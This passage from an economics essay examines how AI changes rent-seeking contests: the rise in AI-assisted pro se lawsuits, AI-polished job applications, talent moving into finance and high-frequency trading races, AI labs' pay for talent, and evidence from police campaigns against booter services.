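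Even when spending on lawsuits stays the same, it can pay for less of lawyers' time. Suppose each side in a lawsuit used to spend $2,500 on ten hours of a lawyer's time, enough for one thorough brief. With AI, an equally good brief takes three hours of the lawyer's time, at $250 an hour, and $500 of software. Each brief now costs $1,250, so each side files two for the same $2,500 but buys only six hours of the lawyer's time. If the software were almost free and each brief took five hours, the lawyer would work ten hours as before. Lawyers therefore lose work to the extent that the money goes to software companies. In this example, the number of lawsuits would have to rise by two-thirds to restore their hours.

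### Would cheaper legal work save clients money?

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that American courts work much this way. They distinguish what lawyers produce, such as briefs, from what clients want, such as a settled dispute. As in Turner's argument about legal precedents, each side responds to cheaper briefs by buying more of them. Clients can also gain by making a case expensive for the other side, since whoever faces the higher costs will usually accept a worse settlement. This tactic, which the Tullock formula leaves out, could raise total spending.

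Their main precedent is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Computer files are faster to search than paper, but computers also created far more material that opposing lawyers could request. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average annual litigation costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. An association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties handed over more than 1,000 pages for every page used at trial.

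This evidence is suggestive at best. Large companies and their lawyers have an interest in complaining about discovery, and Curl and colleagues accept that the effect of digitisation is hard to establish. The companies may simply have faced larger claims in 2008, and doubling the stake in a Tullock contest doubles what each side spends.

Curl and colleagues also point to merger agreements, which grew from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. John Coates, a legal scholar they cite, thinks the extra pages deal with real new risks. If he is right, some of the productivity gain went into better contracts. Negotiating a contract also differs from fighting a lawsuit because both sides can gain from a good agreement.

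Some legal work, such as estate planning, has no opponent to outdo, so cheaper drafting can simply save money. Even in court, page limits restrict the length of briefs. Curl and colleagues concede these points, but add that cases will still have to wait for judges even if legal work becomes almost free.

According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), Tullock looked for ways to reduce the cost of rent-seeking, including limiting the number of contestants and making costs rise more steeply with effort. AI does the opposite by letting more people file and making each additional filing cheaper.

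### More people sue without lawyers

From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoner petitions, involved someone without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that this share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Updated figures in eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) add another 29,323 in 2026 by May. If that count starts in October, as the fiscal year does, the number is still rising, though more slowly.

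Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. It was large in civil rights and consumer credit cases, where writing the complaint is much of the work, and almost zero in patent and securities cases, which require long, expert argument.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) offers a simple model of why people sue without a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while someone without a lawyer wins 30% of the time and puts in work worth $3,000. Claims worth less than $10,000 are not worth bringing. People with claims worth between $10,000 and about $23,300 do best on their own, and those with larger claims do best with a lawyer. If AI reduces the value of the work needed to sue alone from $3,000 to $600, the range for suing alone widens to between $2,000 and about $31,300. Without AI, people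 at the bottom of the new range would have dropped their claims and those at the top would have hired a lawyer.

To separate the effect of AI from other changes in the courts, Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with petitions by prisoners, who presumably have little access to chatbots. By 2025 the share filed without a lawyer had risen 6.6 percentage points more in these cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points more after an adjustment for earlier trends. Prisoners already filed about 90% of their petitions without a lawyer, so their share had little room to rise, but the difference is also clear when measured in odds, which partly adjusts for this. In California's small-claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and the complaint is a one-page form, filings did not rise.

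The text of the complaints is more direct evidence. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, and it flagged AI-written text in one of the 800 from before 2023, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. Their sample includes complaints by lawyers, so it doesn't show how many people without lawyers used AI. None of this proves that AI caused the whole increase, but it is hard to think of another cause that fits both the timing and the types of case.

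### More paper in each case

When legal work takes less effort, people should also do more of it in each case. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the court's record of each motion, response, order and hearing, in the first 180 days of a case. By the second quarter of 2025, cases in which at least one party had no lawyer averaged 23.3 entries, up 38% from before ChatGPT, while cases in which every party had a lawyer averaged 22.5, up 23%.

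All this activity changed the results very little. Cases took about as long as before. Among cases that ended within 180 days and had one side without a lawyer, judges dismissed 63%, compared with 60% before, and the people without lawyers still won outright less than 1% of the time. Effort rose while results stayed much the same, as the Tullock contest predicts when both sides' costs fall. But docket entries don't measure spending, so the comparison can't show whether clients saved money. The 38% and the 23% also come from different sets of cases, so they are poor evidence that opponents were reacting to each other.

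In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, defence lawyer Kristin White says that employment suits by people without lawyers can cost 10% to 15% more to defend than typical ones because the plaintiffs file more motions and demand larger settlements. The Tullock contest model also predicts that a defendant will spend more if AI makes a weak opponent stronger. But White was comparing these suits with typical employment claims, not with similar suits before AI.

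AI-written complaints may do worse than others. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked for signs of AI, such as sentences of very even length, in complaints filed by people without lawyers. In cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with strong signs of AI and 53.6% of the others. People who filed the AI-like complaints cited more law but won no more often. Unedited chatbot text is easier to detect than text written with careful use of AI, so the comparison may exaggerate the harm from using it.

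Courts have less freedom to adopt AI than the people who file cases. Current guidance prohibits federal judges from using it to draft opinions, and only Congress can create more judgeships. Shah and Levy warn that government agencies may struggle in the same way if suing them becomes cheaper but responding to each suit does not.

### Lawsuits worth having

Litigation can increase without an increase in rent-seeking. In the federal district of Vermont, filings by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare for US federal courts*, nearly all the growth came from immigrants asking the court to make the immigration service decide long-stalled applications. They wanted decisions on those applications rather than somebody else's money.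 Online guides suggested drafting the complaint with Microsoft's AI assistant and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it.

Cheaper lawsuits can also prevent harm without anyone going to court, as in Shavell's argument about deterrence. Suppose a landlord could repair a faulty boiler for $200 per flat, and each tenant will suffer $800 of damage if he doesn't. If suing costs a tenant $1,000, nobody sues and the landlord has no reason to repair the boiler. If AI cuts the cost of suing to $100, the landlord makes the repair. Society gains $600 per flat, and still nobody sues. But the same fall in cost would let a dishonest tenant invent damage and demand $300 not to sue.

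In Shah and Levy's data, quick settlements in cases where one side had no lawyer rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some defendants probably paid for harm they had done, while others paid because fighting would have cost more, so the settlements don't show which kind of claim is more common.

*The New Pro Se* adds that filing a complaint can be valuable even to a plaintiff who loses, because a court has heard them. First-time plaintiffs filed 79.4% of the complaints with strong signs of AI, compared with 70.2% of the others. This suggests that AI did more than help a few habitual litigants file more suits, although "first-time" means only that the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample.

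### Patents

Patent suits are closer to the usual idea of rent-seeking, especially when the plaintiff earns money only by licensing patents or suing over them. According to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report*, patent suits in American district courts rose 12% from 2024 to 2025, and suits by such plaintiffs rose 21.6%.

AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the increase in patent infringement cases. ip fray's *U.S. district court patent infringement cases peaked in 2025* reports a pullback in 2026, when AI was much more capable. And in 2025, when cases were at their peak, patent applications fell 9% to their lowest level since 2019, according to *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth* (Davis, 2026).

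Bloomberg Government's *Sharp Drop in Patent Challenges Shows Shift From Volume to Value* reports that IP Edge, a prolific plaintiff that used to file many small patent claims aimed at quick settlements, plans to concentrate on fewer, more valuable cases. One would expect the opposite if AI made patent suits much cheaper. Drafting a complaint may have been too small a part of the cost for AI to make much difference.

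### What lawyers do and earn

Lawyers do not seem to have lost many clients to self-representation. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of federal cases in which every party had a lawyer rose by 21% between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, but remained slightly below its 2019 level. Adjusted for inflation, household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12% above its 2010s trend. Most of that gap had opened by 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't be the main cause.

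Employment of lawyers had not collapsed either by 2024, when the figures end. Law firms employed 4.1% more lawyers that year than their earlier trend would predict. Companies' own legal departments employed 13.6% fewer than their trend would predict, although that trend had been unusually steep. These departments employed 29.0% of private-sector lawyers in 2024, almost the same share as in 2019. That share might have risen if AI had let companies do their own legal work instead of using law firms.

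In 2025, revenue at the 100 largest American law firms rose by 13%, and their hourly rates rose by about 9%. Billable hours rose by only 0.1% at 50 of these firms, but grew faster at midsize firms, which charge less.

Zhang and colleagues explain how AI could contribute to this pattern. Suppose a firm sells 50 hours of difficult work at $1,000 an hour and 50 hours of routine work at $600, for an average of $800. If a cheaper firm uses AI to win 20 of the routine hours, the first firm's average rises to $850 without any price increase. The first firm may also raise its prices, because its remaining clients care less about cost. However, clients were already moving routine work to cheaper firms before generative AI, and a busy year for mergers could also raise fees.

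If the rise in the top rates firms charge reaches the lawyers themselves, the return to ability in law is growing, but partners may keep the increase instead of paying their staff more. By Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's reasoning, a higher return would draw more people of high ability into law, although much of what large firms do, such as arranging deals, can be productive.

The growth in lawsuits by people without lawyers probably has little effect on where talent goes. In 2025 there were about 18,280 more of these cases than the earlier average, and only the defence side needed more lawyers for them. If each case took a defence lawyer 60 hours, and a lawyer bills 1,800 hours a year, the extra cases would occupy about 600 lawyers. American law firms employ more than 400,000. The count excludes state courts, which handle over 90% of legal cases, so the total could be much larger, but even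 ten times as many lawyers would be only about 1.5% of that workforce.

These figures may soon be a poor guide. On a test of realistic legal tasks by the company Harvey, the best AI system met every requirement on about 7% of tasks in May 2026 and 25% in October. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that produces other legal AI tests, think limited reliability may explain why companies haven't brought more work in-house. If so, a few more improvements of this size could quickly change lawyers' employment. Junior lawyers would probably be affected first, since they do more of the routine drafting.

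### Job applications as a contest

When 100 people apply for one job, 99 will be rejected however well they write their applications. In a Tullock contest with *n* equal contestants, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize's value. Together, two contestants spend half its value, and ten spend 90%. Some of the effort put into applications has social value because it helps employers put people in jobs they can do well, but the rest only changes who gets the job.

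*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) describes admission to doctoral programmes as a contest in which each research assistant who uses AI to produce more impressive work lowers the others' chances. Everyone therefore has a reason to use AI, even if all would be better off without it.

AI has already made polished applications less informative. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites a study by Cui and colleagues, who found that an AI writing tool halved the link between the quality of a cover letter and the chance of a reply. Employers gave more weight to work histories. Galdin and Silbert studied the same hiring platform and found that employers became much less willing to pay extra for applicants who tailored their applications.

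Cetemen and Ozdenoren built their own model to study who works harder when people can buy work that looks like theirs. In a simplified example of the main mechanism, a good job is worth an extra $10,000, and applicants prove their ability by completing sample projects. Each project takes $1,000 worth of effort for an average applicant and $500 for an able one. An average applicant would complete at most ten, so an able applicant can stand out by completing eleven, which takes $5,500 worth of effort. If AI lowers the average applicant's cost to $700 per project, that applicant would complete up to 14. The able applicant, who still works by hand, now needs 15, which takes $7,500 worth of effort.

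If AI can produce a whole project for $100, both applicants will buy their projects, and the number they submit will no longer show who is more able. In the full model, too, the most able people work harder than before unless AI is very cheap, while people who buy AI output work less. In education, where an essay may have no value except as a signal, AI makes most students worse off and none better off, as long as the signal still reveals ability. Any gain goes to the companies that sell AI. If the work is useful in itself and AI is cheap enough, everyone can gain.

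Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, reach a similar result by dividing effort into routine and creative work. AI makes routine work more productive for everyone, while creative work still depends on ability. In their model, competition leads less able people to raise their scores by doing too much routine work. If AI becomes powerful enough, everyone relies on routine work and employers can't tell who is able.

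They tested part of this on nearly 1,500 programs that people had submitted to competitions on Kaggle, a data science website. More able contestants used more creative techniques but about the same number of routine ones. The results support the distinction between creative and routine effort, but the competitions took place before ChatGPT, so they don't show how AI affects hiring. The assumption that AI adds little to creative work is much less safe now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics.

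If employers can't recognise able applicants, they will tend to pay them more like average ones. That would narrow pay differences in lawful work, which could push able people toward predation. Established workers can show employers their work histories, but a 22-year-old programmer looking for a first job has none.

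## Finance: evidence on where the most able graduates go

American finance is the best-measured case of talent following pay, because records of its workers' pay and education go back more than a century. Around 1930, finance paid well and employed unusually educated people. By 1980 it paid about the same as other private industries, but by 2000 its relative pay and education had returned almost exactly to their 1930 levels.

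### A century of pay

Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, reconstructed the history of pay in finance from censuses, household surveys and national accounts. In 1933 finance paid 42% more than its workers' education would explain. That premium had vanished by 1980 but reached 51% by 2005, and for top executives it rose to 250%.

They attribute much of the swing to regulation. After the banking crisis of 1929–33, the United States restricted what banks could do, most importantly through the Glass-Steagall Act, and skilled workers left finance. Skilled workers returned when the government loosened the rules in the 1980s and 1990s. Pay rose fastest around Wall Street. In New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, average pay in finance rose from 1.2 times that in other private industries in 1980 to 3.1 times in 2005. In the rest of the country,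 it rose from 0.9 to 1.6 times.

Computers seem to have mattered less than regulation. Financial firms began to invest more heavily in computers in the 1960s, but their workers' relative pay and education did not rise until after 1980, when the rules changed. If AI follows the same pattern, its effect on pay in finance will depend partly on what the law allows firms to do with it.

A single country that tightened its rules once and loosened them once provides few independent observations, so evidence from other countries helps. Boustanifar, Grant and Reshef found in *Wages and Human Capital in Finance* (2016) that skill levels and skilled workers' pay in finance generally rose in developed countries between 1970 and 2005, though not in all. Philippon and Reshef also cite research that found a similar rise in Britain, which deregulated, but not in France or Germany, which did not.

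The premium overstates how much a typical person would gain by entering finance, partly because pay there had become riskier. For a fairly cautious worker, that would reduce the value of a 50% premium to between 20% and 30%. The premium also partly reflects who works in finance. Using survey data to compare different people with similar education and experience, Philippon and Reshef found that the premium rose over time from about 5% to more than 20%. When they followed the same people into or out of the industry, they found only about a third of that increase. Errors in the data can shrink the second estimate, but the gap between the two suggests that finance was attracting more able people.

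Baumol's concern applies to finance only if finance attracts able people, regulation affects how many it attracts, and its jobs add less to society than the other jobs those people could take. Philippon and Reshef say their results support the first two conditions but cannot test the third.

### Choosing a career

Graduates choose a career as well as a starting salary. Ellul, Pagano and Scognamiglio (2026) reconstructed 11,255 American careers from online résumés in *Careers in Finance*. Twenty years after their first job, 75% of these workers were still in the industry where they had started, counting everything outside finance as one industry. Acemoglu's assumption that people choose an occupation for life therefore fits finance fairly well.

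The résumés gave job titles but not pay, so Ellul and colleagues gave each job the average pay for its title, sector and year. By this measure, people who started in finance earned 40% more than others at first and 67% more after 30 years. But because the pay figures are averages, they don't show how pay varies with ability among people in the same job.

Ellul and colleagues found that asset management and investment banking offered the best careers even after adjusting for risk, with high tech second. The gap between finance and high tech narrowed for people who started work between 1990 and 2006. Philippon and Reshef found a rising premium in finance, but they measured what everyone in the industry earned in a given year, while Ellul and colleagues measured what each group of newcomers earned over its first ten years. Someone who joined an investment bank in 2006, for example, entered a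 very well-paid industry, but their first ten years included the crash two years later.

When career prospects in asset management and investment banking improved, more people started there and fewer started in high tech. From 1990 to 2020, the share of newcomers entering finance fell markedly while high tech's share rose. These findings are correlations, and they depend on the assumption that people foresaw their later earnings reasonably well. But the careers of Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) graduates shifted in the same direction. According to the MIT Alumni Association's *Info Capture*, about half of those who went straight to work in 2006 joined finance or consulting, but by 2016 information technology was the leading field.

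### What science and engineering lost

The graduates who enter finance are not necessarily those who would contribute most to science. In *Innovating in Science and Engineering or "Cashing In" on Wall Street?*, Shu (2016) matched MIT graduates to American patent records. Among science and engineering graduates from 1994 to 2008, those with grades one standard deviation higher were 28% more likely to become inventors and produced 40% more patents. They were also less likely to enter finance. About 8.8% of science and engineering graduates in the classes of 2006 to 2008 took their first job in finance, and an increase of one standard deviation in grades lowered that chance by 3.9 percentage points.

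By March 2013, the average science or engineering graduate from the classes of 1994 to 2008 had received 0.57 patents. If 88 of every 1,000 graduates went into finance and would otherwise have patented at that rate, the loss would be roughly 50 patents, compared with about 570 for the whole thousand. The true loss was probably smaller, because the graduates who went into finance had lower grades than average.

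Shu also studied 462 top performers in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for university students, and found that the winners among them were less likely than the rest to work in finance. This doesn't fit easily with a simple reading of Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which the most able people choose the work that pays most for ability. Shu suggests that finance and science reward different abilities. The graduates who went into finance were more likely to have joined sports teams and fraternities, and reported learning less about any one subject in depth.

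High grades can also reflect interest in a subject, so a brilliant student bored by engineering might look mediocre in this study. Shu's data on first jobs end in 2008, and trading has relied more on mathematics and programming since then. The appeal of finance can also affect what students learn before they graduate. After the financial crisis, between 3% and 4% of the MIT class of 2012 apparently chose science or engineering instead of management or economics, and these students had arrived with below-average academic records.

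Finance may have reduced the number of founders more than the number of inventors. Nandini Gupta and Isaac Hacamo studied the résumés of 70,000 people who graduated from leading American engineering schools between 1998 and 2008, and followed their careers over five years, according to the article *How engineers get into banking. And why they stay there*. Ellul and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the finance boom of the early 2000s drew engineers into the industry and made them less likely to start companies later. This is compatible with Shu's results, because founders need the mix of analytical and social skills that financial firms seem to look for. But many people start companies in their thirties or later, so five years may be too short to tell whether finance stopped these engineers from starting companies or only delayed them.

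### Racing for microseconds

Whether society lost anything when these graduates chose finance also depends on what they did there. In some high-speed trading, firms compete almost entirely over who gets a profit. Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 each when prices on another market show they are now worth £10.01. The first firm to reach the exchange can buy them and make £10 at the dealer's expense. A firm that buys a faster connection and beats its rival by five millionths of a second gets the £10 the rival would have made. The price corrects at almost the same moment either way, so nobody outside the race benefits from the faster connection.

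Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how common such races are. Because ordinary market data show only the winner, they used 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel (NBER, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*). The messages covered shares in 350 large companies on 43 days in the autumn of 2015.

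Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each of the 100 largest companies. Races most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms had more than 80% of all wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest possible price change. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes add up to about $5 billion a year in share trading worldwide. Dealers who keep losing races have to offer everyone worse prices to cover their losses. This is like a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Ending the races would make it about 17% cheaper for investors to trade promptly.

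The money at stake also limits how many skilled people firms can employ in these races. If firms spent the whole $5 billion on staff who cost $500,000 a year each, they could employ 10,000 people worldwide, but they also spend heavily on equipment and keep some of the money as profit. The estimate leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, and it extrapolates from one exchange in 2015, so the true limit could be several times higher. Even so, the races probably employ a small share of the financial workforce, though the people in that share may be very able.

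### Dealers and front-runners

High-speed traders also do useful work when they act as dealers, buying shares immediately from investors who might otherwise have to wait for a buyer. Glode and Ordoñez apply their model of producing and taking to firms that can both act as dealers and trade ahead of other dealers, which is called front-running. A front-runner that detects a large order on one exchange can buy the shares on another before the rest of the order arrives, then resell them at a higher price.

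Suppose a prompt trade is worth $1 to a dealer and its client together, and the dealer keeps 40 cents. The dealer can match half of its trades with other clients. It has to make the rest with other firms, and on each of those, front-runners move the price against it by 10 cents. It therefore loses 5 cents on an average trade, or 12.5% of its earnings. If it could match 80% of its trades with other clients, it would lose only 2 cents, or 5%.

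As in the main model, technology that improves both activities shifts resources toward taking, which here means front-running. In the trading version, competition could also push firms toward front-running. If it forces dealers to charge clients 20 cents instead of 40, serving clients becomes less profitable, but a front-runner can still take 10 cents from each exposed trade.

Glode and Ordoñez cite studies that found high-speed firms both supplying prompt trades to investors and exploiting investors' large orders, which is a reason not to treat all high-speed trading as rent-seeking. The 17% saving doesn't justify treating it that way either, because it measures the cost of the races and is not evidence against the dealing that accounts for the rest of what investors pay.

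The best defence of trading is that accurate prices steer investors away from failing projects, but this benefit depends on how much sooner the price changes. A month's warning may change an investor's decision, but five millionths of a second is too little to matter. An analyst who spends weeks studying a company can therefore be doing productive work even if a trader at the same firm is only competing to trade first.

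### How AI could raise pay in finance

Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, show how AI could raise analysts' pay even though it can already do much of their work. A *rent* in their sense is pay beyond what a worker would need to accept the job and its effort. Someone doing useful work can earn a rent too, so earning one doesn't necessarily involve rent-seeking. Philippon and Reshef (2009), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry*, estimated that rents made up 30% to 50% of the pay gap between finance and other private industries in the years before the financial crisis.

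In Colliard and Zhao's model, investors can see whether an investment succeeds but not how hard the worker tried, so they pay a bonus for success. Suppose software alone gives an investment a 30% chance of success, a diligent worker raises it to 50%, and the worker needs $20,000 to make up for the effort. Since effort adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a bonus, the bonus has to be $100,000. The diligent worker then expects to earn $50,000, which leaves a rent of $30,000 after subtracting the $20,000 for effort.

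AI now raises the software's own chance of success to 45%, and the worker's effort still adds 20 percentage points. So the bonus must stay at $100,000, but the worker collects it more often without working any harder. Colliard and Zhao call this the free-riding effect.

| | Before AI | With AI and the worker | With AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 65% | 45% |
| Worker's expected pay | $50,000 | $65,000 | $0 |
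| Worker's rent | $30,000 | $45,000 | $0 |
| Investors' expected return if success pays $300,000 | $100,000 | $130,000 | $135,000 |
| Investors' expected return if success pays $400,000 | $150,000 | $195,000 | $180,000 |

If success pays $400,000, investors keep the worker, whose rent rises by half. If it pays $300,000, they gain $5,000 by dismissing the worker and using AI alone. The worker loses a rent of $45,000, so together they are $40,000 worse off than if the worker had stayed. Rents in this model can therefore rise steadily as AI improves and then suddenly fall to zero.

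In the model, AI's effect on the number of jobs depends on which tasks it gets better at. Some firms have abler staff and give them more of the work, while others rely more on software. If AI improves at tasks that every firm has already automated, such as data analysis, investors move money toward the firms with abler staff, which pay out less of the gain in bonuses. Those firms use more labour per dollar invested, so employment rises, provided both kinds of firm were already attracting money. Total rents could rise or fall, because abler workers earn smaller rents per dollar invested.

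If AI instead improves at tasks that only the more automated firms had given to software, investors move money to those firms. Employment then falls and rents rise, unless capital is so plentiful that investors had been keeping some of it in safe assets. If so, both kinds of firm attract new money, and employment rises too. Colliard and Zhao think general-purpose AI probably improves at this kind of task, and they predict fewer jobs in finance, with larger rents for each job.

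That prediction holds only if firms still need people for some of the work, which becomes less likely as AI improves. The model also does not include career choice. If finance offers fewer but more lucrative jobs, more students may prepare for it than it can employ, and some of their effort will go into outdoing each other's applications.

Earlier evidence points the other way for at least one occupation. Grennan and Michaely (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and High-Skilled Work*, studied financial analysts whose work overlapped with what AI could do. The analysts' research became less original, which reduced their pay, and some left the profession, disproportionately the most accurate. The study predates ChatGPT, but it shows that able people can respond quickly when AI lowers the reward for their skill. The analysts who left took jobs outside research, which could include trading or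 work outside finance. If AI drives able people from analysing companies to competing to trade first, finance will become less productive even if it loses no staff.

### Trading firms and AI laboratories

Technology companies were competing with trading firms for staff before the AI boom. Revelio Labs' *Why Non-Competes are Damaging the Finance Sector* (2022) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft were the most common destinations for engineers, data scientists and researchers leaving quantitative trading firms and hedge funds. Non-compete clauses explain part of this. They stop people who leave a trading firm from joining a rival for a set period, but a technology company may not count as a rival. Without these clauses, some of these people might have stayed in trading.

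All four companies develop AI, but the data cover technical staff in general and date from six months before the release of ChatGPT. Ellul and colleagues' figures on newcomers stop in 2020. Together, the two datasets are good evidence that technology companies and finance compete for the same people. AI development probably now draws some of those people out of trading, but these figures cannot show how many, or whether trading firms have raised pay enough to keep most of them.

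There is also a theoretical reason to expect AI laboratories to pay exceptional people very well. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, argues that AI makes small advantages in expert judgment very valuable, because one good decision can be applied everywhere at little cost. This could raise the return to ability in trading too, but a trading strategy usually earns less as more money follows it, because its own trades move the price. A better AI model can serve a billion people without losing value as more people use it.

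When an engineer leaves a high-speed trading firm for an AI laboratory, the firm can still profit from trading faster than its rivals. It therefore has a reason to hire a replacement, perhaps someone who would otherwise have designed medical equipment. The loss to production then moves to another industry. Trading would permanently employ fewer talented people only if the profits from speed shrank, if other work came to pay better for everyone able to do the trading job, or if AI took over the engineering.

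### Does AI development count as production?

A new AI model can add to total wealth by helping people write software, prove theorems or diagnose disease, but part of the reward for building it comes from beating rivals. Suppose a laboratory releases a model two months before a competitor would have released one just as good, and earns an extra $500 million, almost all from customers who would otherwise have paid the competitor. If having the model two months sooner is worth $100 million to those customers, the private return to hurrying is five times the social return.

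An AI laboratory that beats a rival by two months resembles the winner of a trading race, but two months matter much more to a customer than five millionths of a second. The laboratory can also earn less than its work is worth, because other companies learn from its methods and users often gain far more than they pay. Shu notes a longstanding consensus among economists that new technology brings large benefits to people other than its inventor. Whether an AI researcher is paid more or less than the work adds therefore depends on how much of it is new and how much only brings forward what a rival was about to do.

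AI models can also help fraudsters and hackers. A researcher who improves a model is still doing productive work if customers pay for it because it is useful to them, but the harm that others do with it must be subtracted from the social return. If the researcher's laboratory lobbies for rules whose only effect is to keep competitors out, that lobbying is rent-seeking.

AI laboratories also compete by hiring each other's researchers. If one doubles a researcher's pay to lure her from a competitor, and she does much the same work, most of the extra pay is a transfer from the laboratory's investors to her, which by itself does society little harm. But high pay also attracts people from outside AI, and what society loses then depends on what they were doing before. It loses almost nothing when an engineer stops making trades a few microseconds faster, but the loss could be large if a biologist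 leaves a vaccine unfinished.

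## Evidence on policies that change the relative rewards

Governments can tax incomes, pursue criminals, and rewrite the rules of courts and markets. Such policies can lower the payoff from taking, raise the payoff from producing, give displaced people other work, or make it harder for AI to substitute for skilled criminals. Some of the best measurements come from police campaigns against booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee. Even there, researchers mostly counted attacks and learned little about what the people behind them did next.

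### Closing down booters

*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, counts weekly attacks around the world using records from decoy servers set up to look like machines that booters could exploit. The researchers fitted a trend and a seasonal pattern to the counts from June 2016 to April 2019, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number. Five drops stood out, each close in time to a police action, a court case or the closure of a marketplace.

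| Event | Attacks compared with the expected number | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the botnet Mirai, and other police actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter addresses, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

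The researchers looked for falls in attacks and then for events that could explain them, so some of these matches could be coincidences, though differences between countries make that less likely. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States, France, Germany and Poland but more than doubled in the Netherlands, presumably in revenge, because Dutch police had led the operation. Other well-publicised sentences had no visible effect, so Collier and colleagues concluded that court cases do not reliably reduce attacks.

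A larger operation followed in December 2022, when the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that attacks fell by 20% to 40% but recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may explain only part of the fall. In May 2023 police seized 13 more addresses. All of those booters came back, typically within two days, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

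The first operation hurt the sellers more than it reduced the number of attacks. Of the 48 booters, 23 never returned, and those that did had lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. In May 2023, one operator advertised as a freelance developer, listing six programming languages and low prices for small projects. That is a move from predation to production, though Vu and colleagues don't say whether anyone hired the operator. Forum members have since complained that AI is making freelance programming jobs scarce, so this way out of crime may be harder to take today.

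Taking down booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, makes predation less rewarding and does little harm to legitimate users, since people use booters mostly for illegal attacks. Cutting off payments has a similar effect. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the customers of the booter vDOS who had paid through PayPal switched to bitcoin. But running a booter takes less skill than breaking into a company, and the people who give up first are probably the least committed. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that it would be a win if repeated takedowns left booters as a niche service for more committed criminals. There would then be less predation, but a larger share of the remaining offenders might be skilled.

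### Warning people who search for booters

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements aimed at young people in the country. Those who searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, saw a warning that such attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, indexed to 100 for both countries in June 2016. During 2017 the trend's slope was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the advertisements ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1. Attacks on Britain began growing again a couple of months after the campaign ended. The researchers think the warnings kept new users out by challenging a common belief that using a booter is harmless and practically legal.

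Police in other countries copied the idea, with less success. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. They used the same source of attack data but a stronger design, comparing each country with similar countries that had no campaign. In Portugal attacks fell by 36% relative to the comparison countries, and during one of the Dutch campaigns they rose by 30%. The other five estimates, from a 27% fall in Denmark to a 14% rise in Finland, were not statistically significant. (In Norway, Google ended the campaign early because it thought the police had broken its advertising rules.)

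With seven tests, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will look significant even if no campaign has any effect. The estimates are also imprecise. Finland's, for example, is compatible with a fall of a fifth or a rise of a half. The results don't rule out a modest benefit, but they make it harder to believe that cheap advertisements alone stopped the growth in Britain. Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that the NCA was also visiting suspected users at home at the time. A British court also sentenced a 19-year-old over vDOS in the month the campaign began.

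Both studies count attacks on a country's computers because most attackers' locations are unknown. In one booter's records, 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that is typical, a campaign that stopped half of all Dutch users would cut attacks on Dutch targets by only about a quarter.

### Diversion into legal work

Diversion schemes try to keep young offenders out of court, and some also try to find a lawful use for their skills. Dutch police and prosecutors created Hack_Right for young people caught committing computer crimes for the first time. According to *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers*, it places them in organisations that teach them ethical hacking (finding security flaws with the owner's permission). The scheme acts on displacement by improving the prospects of lawful work for the kind of people gangs might want to hire.

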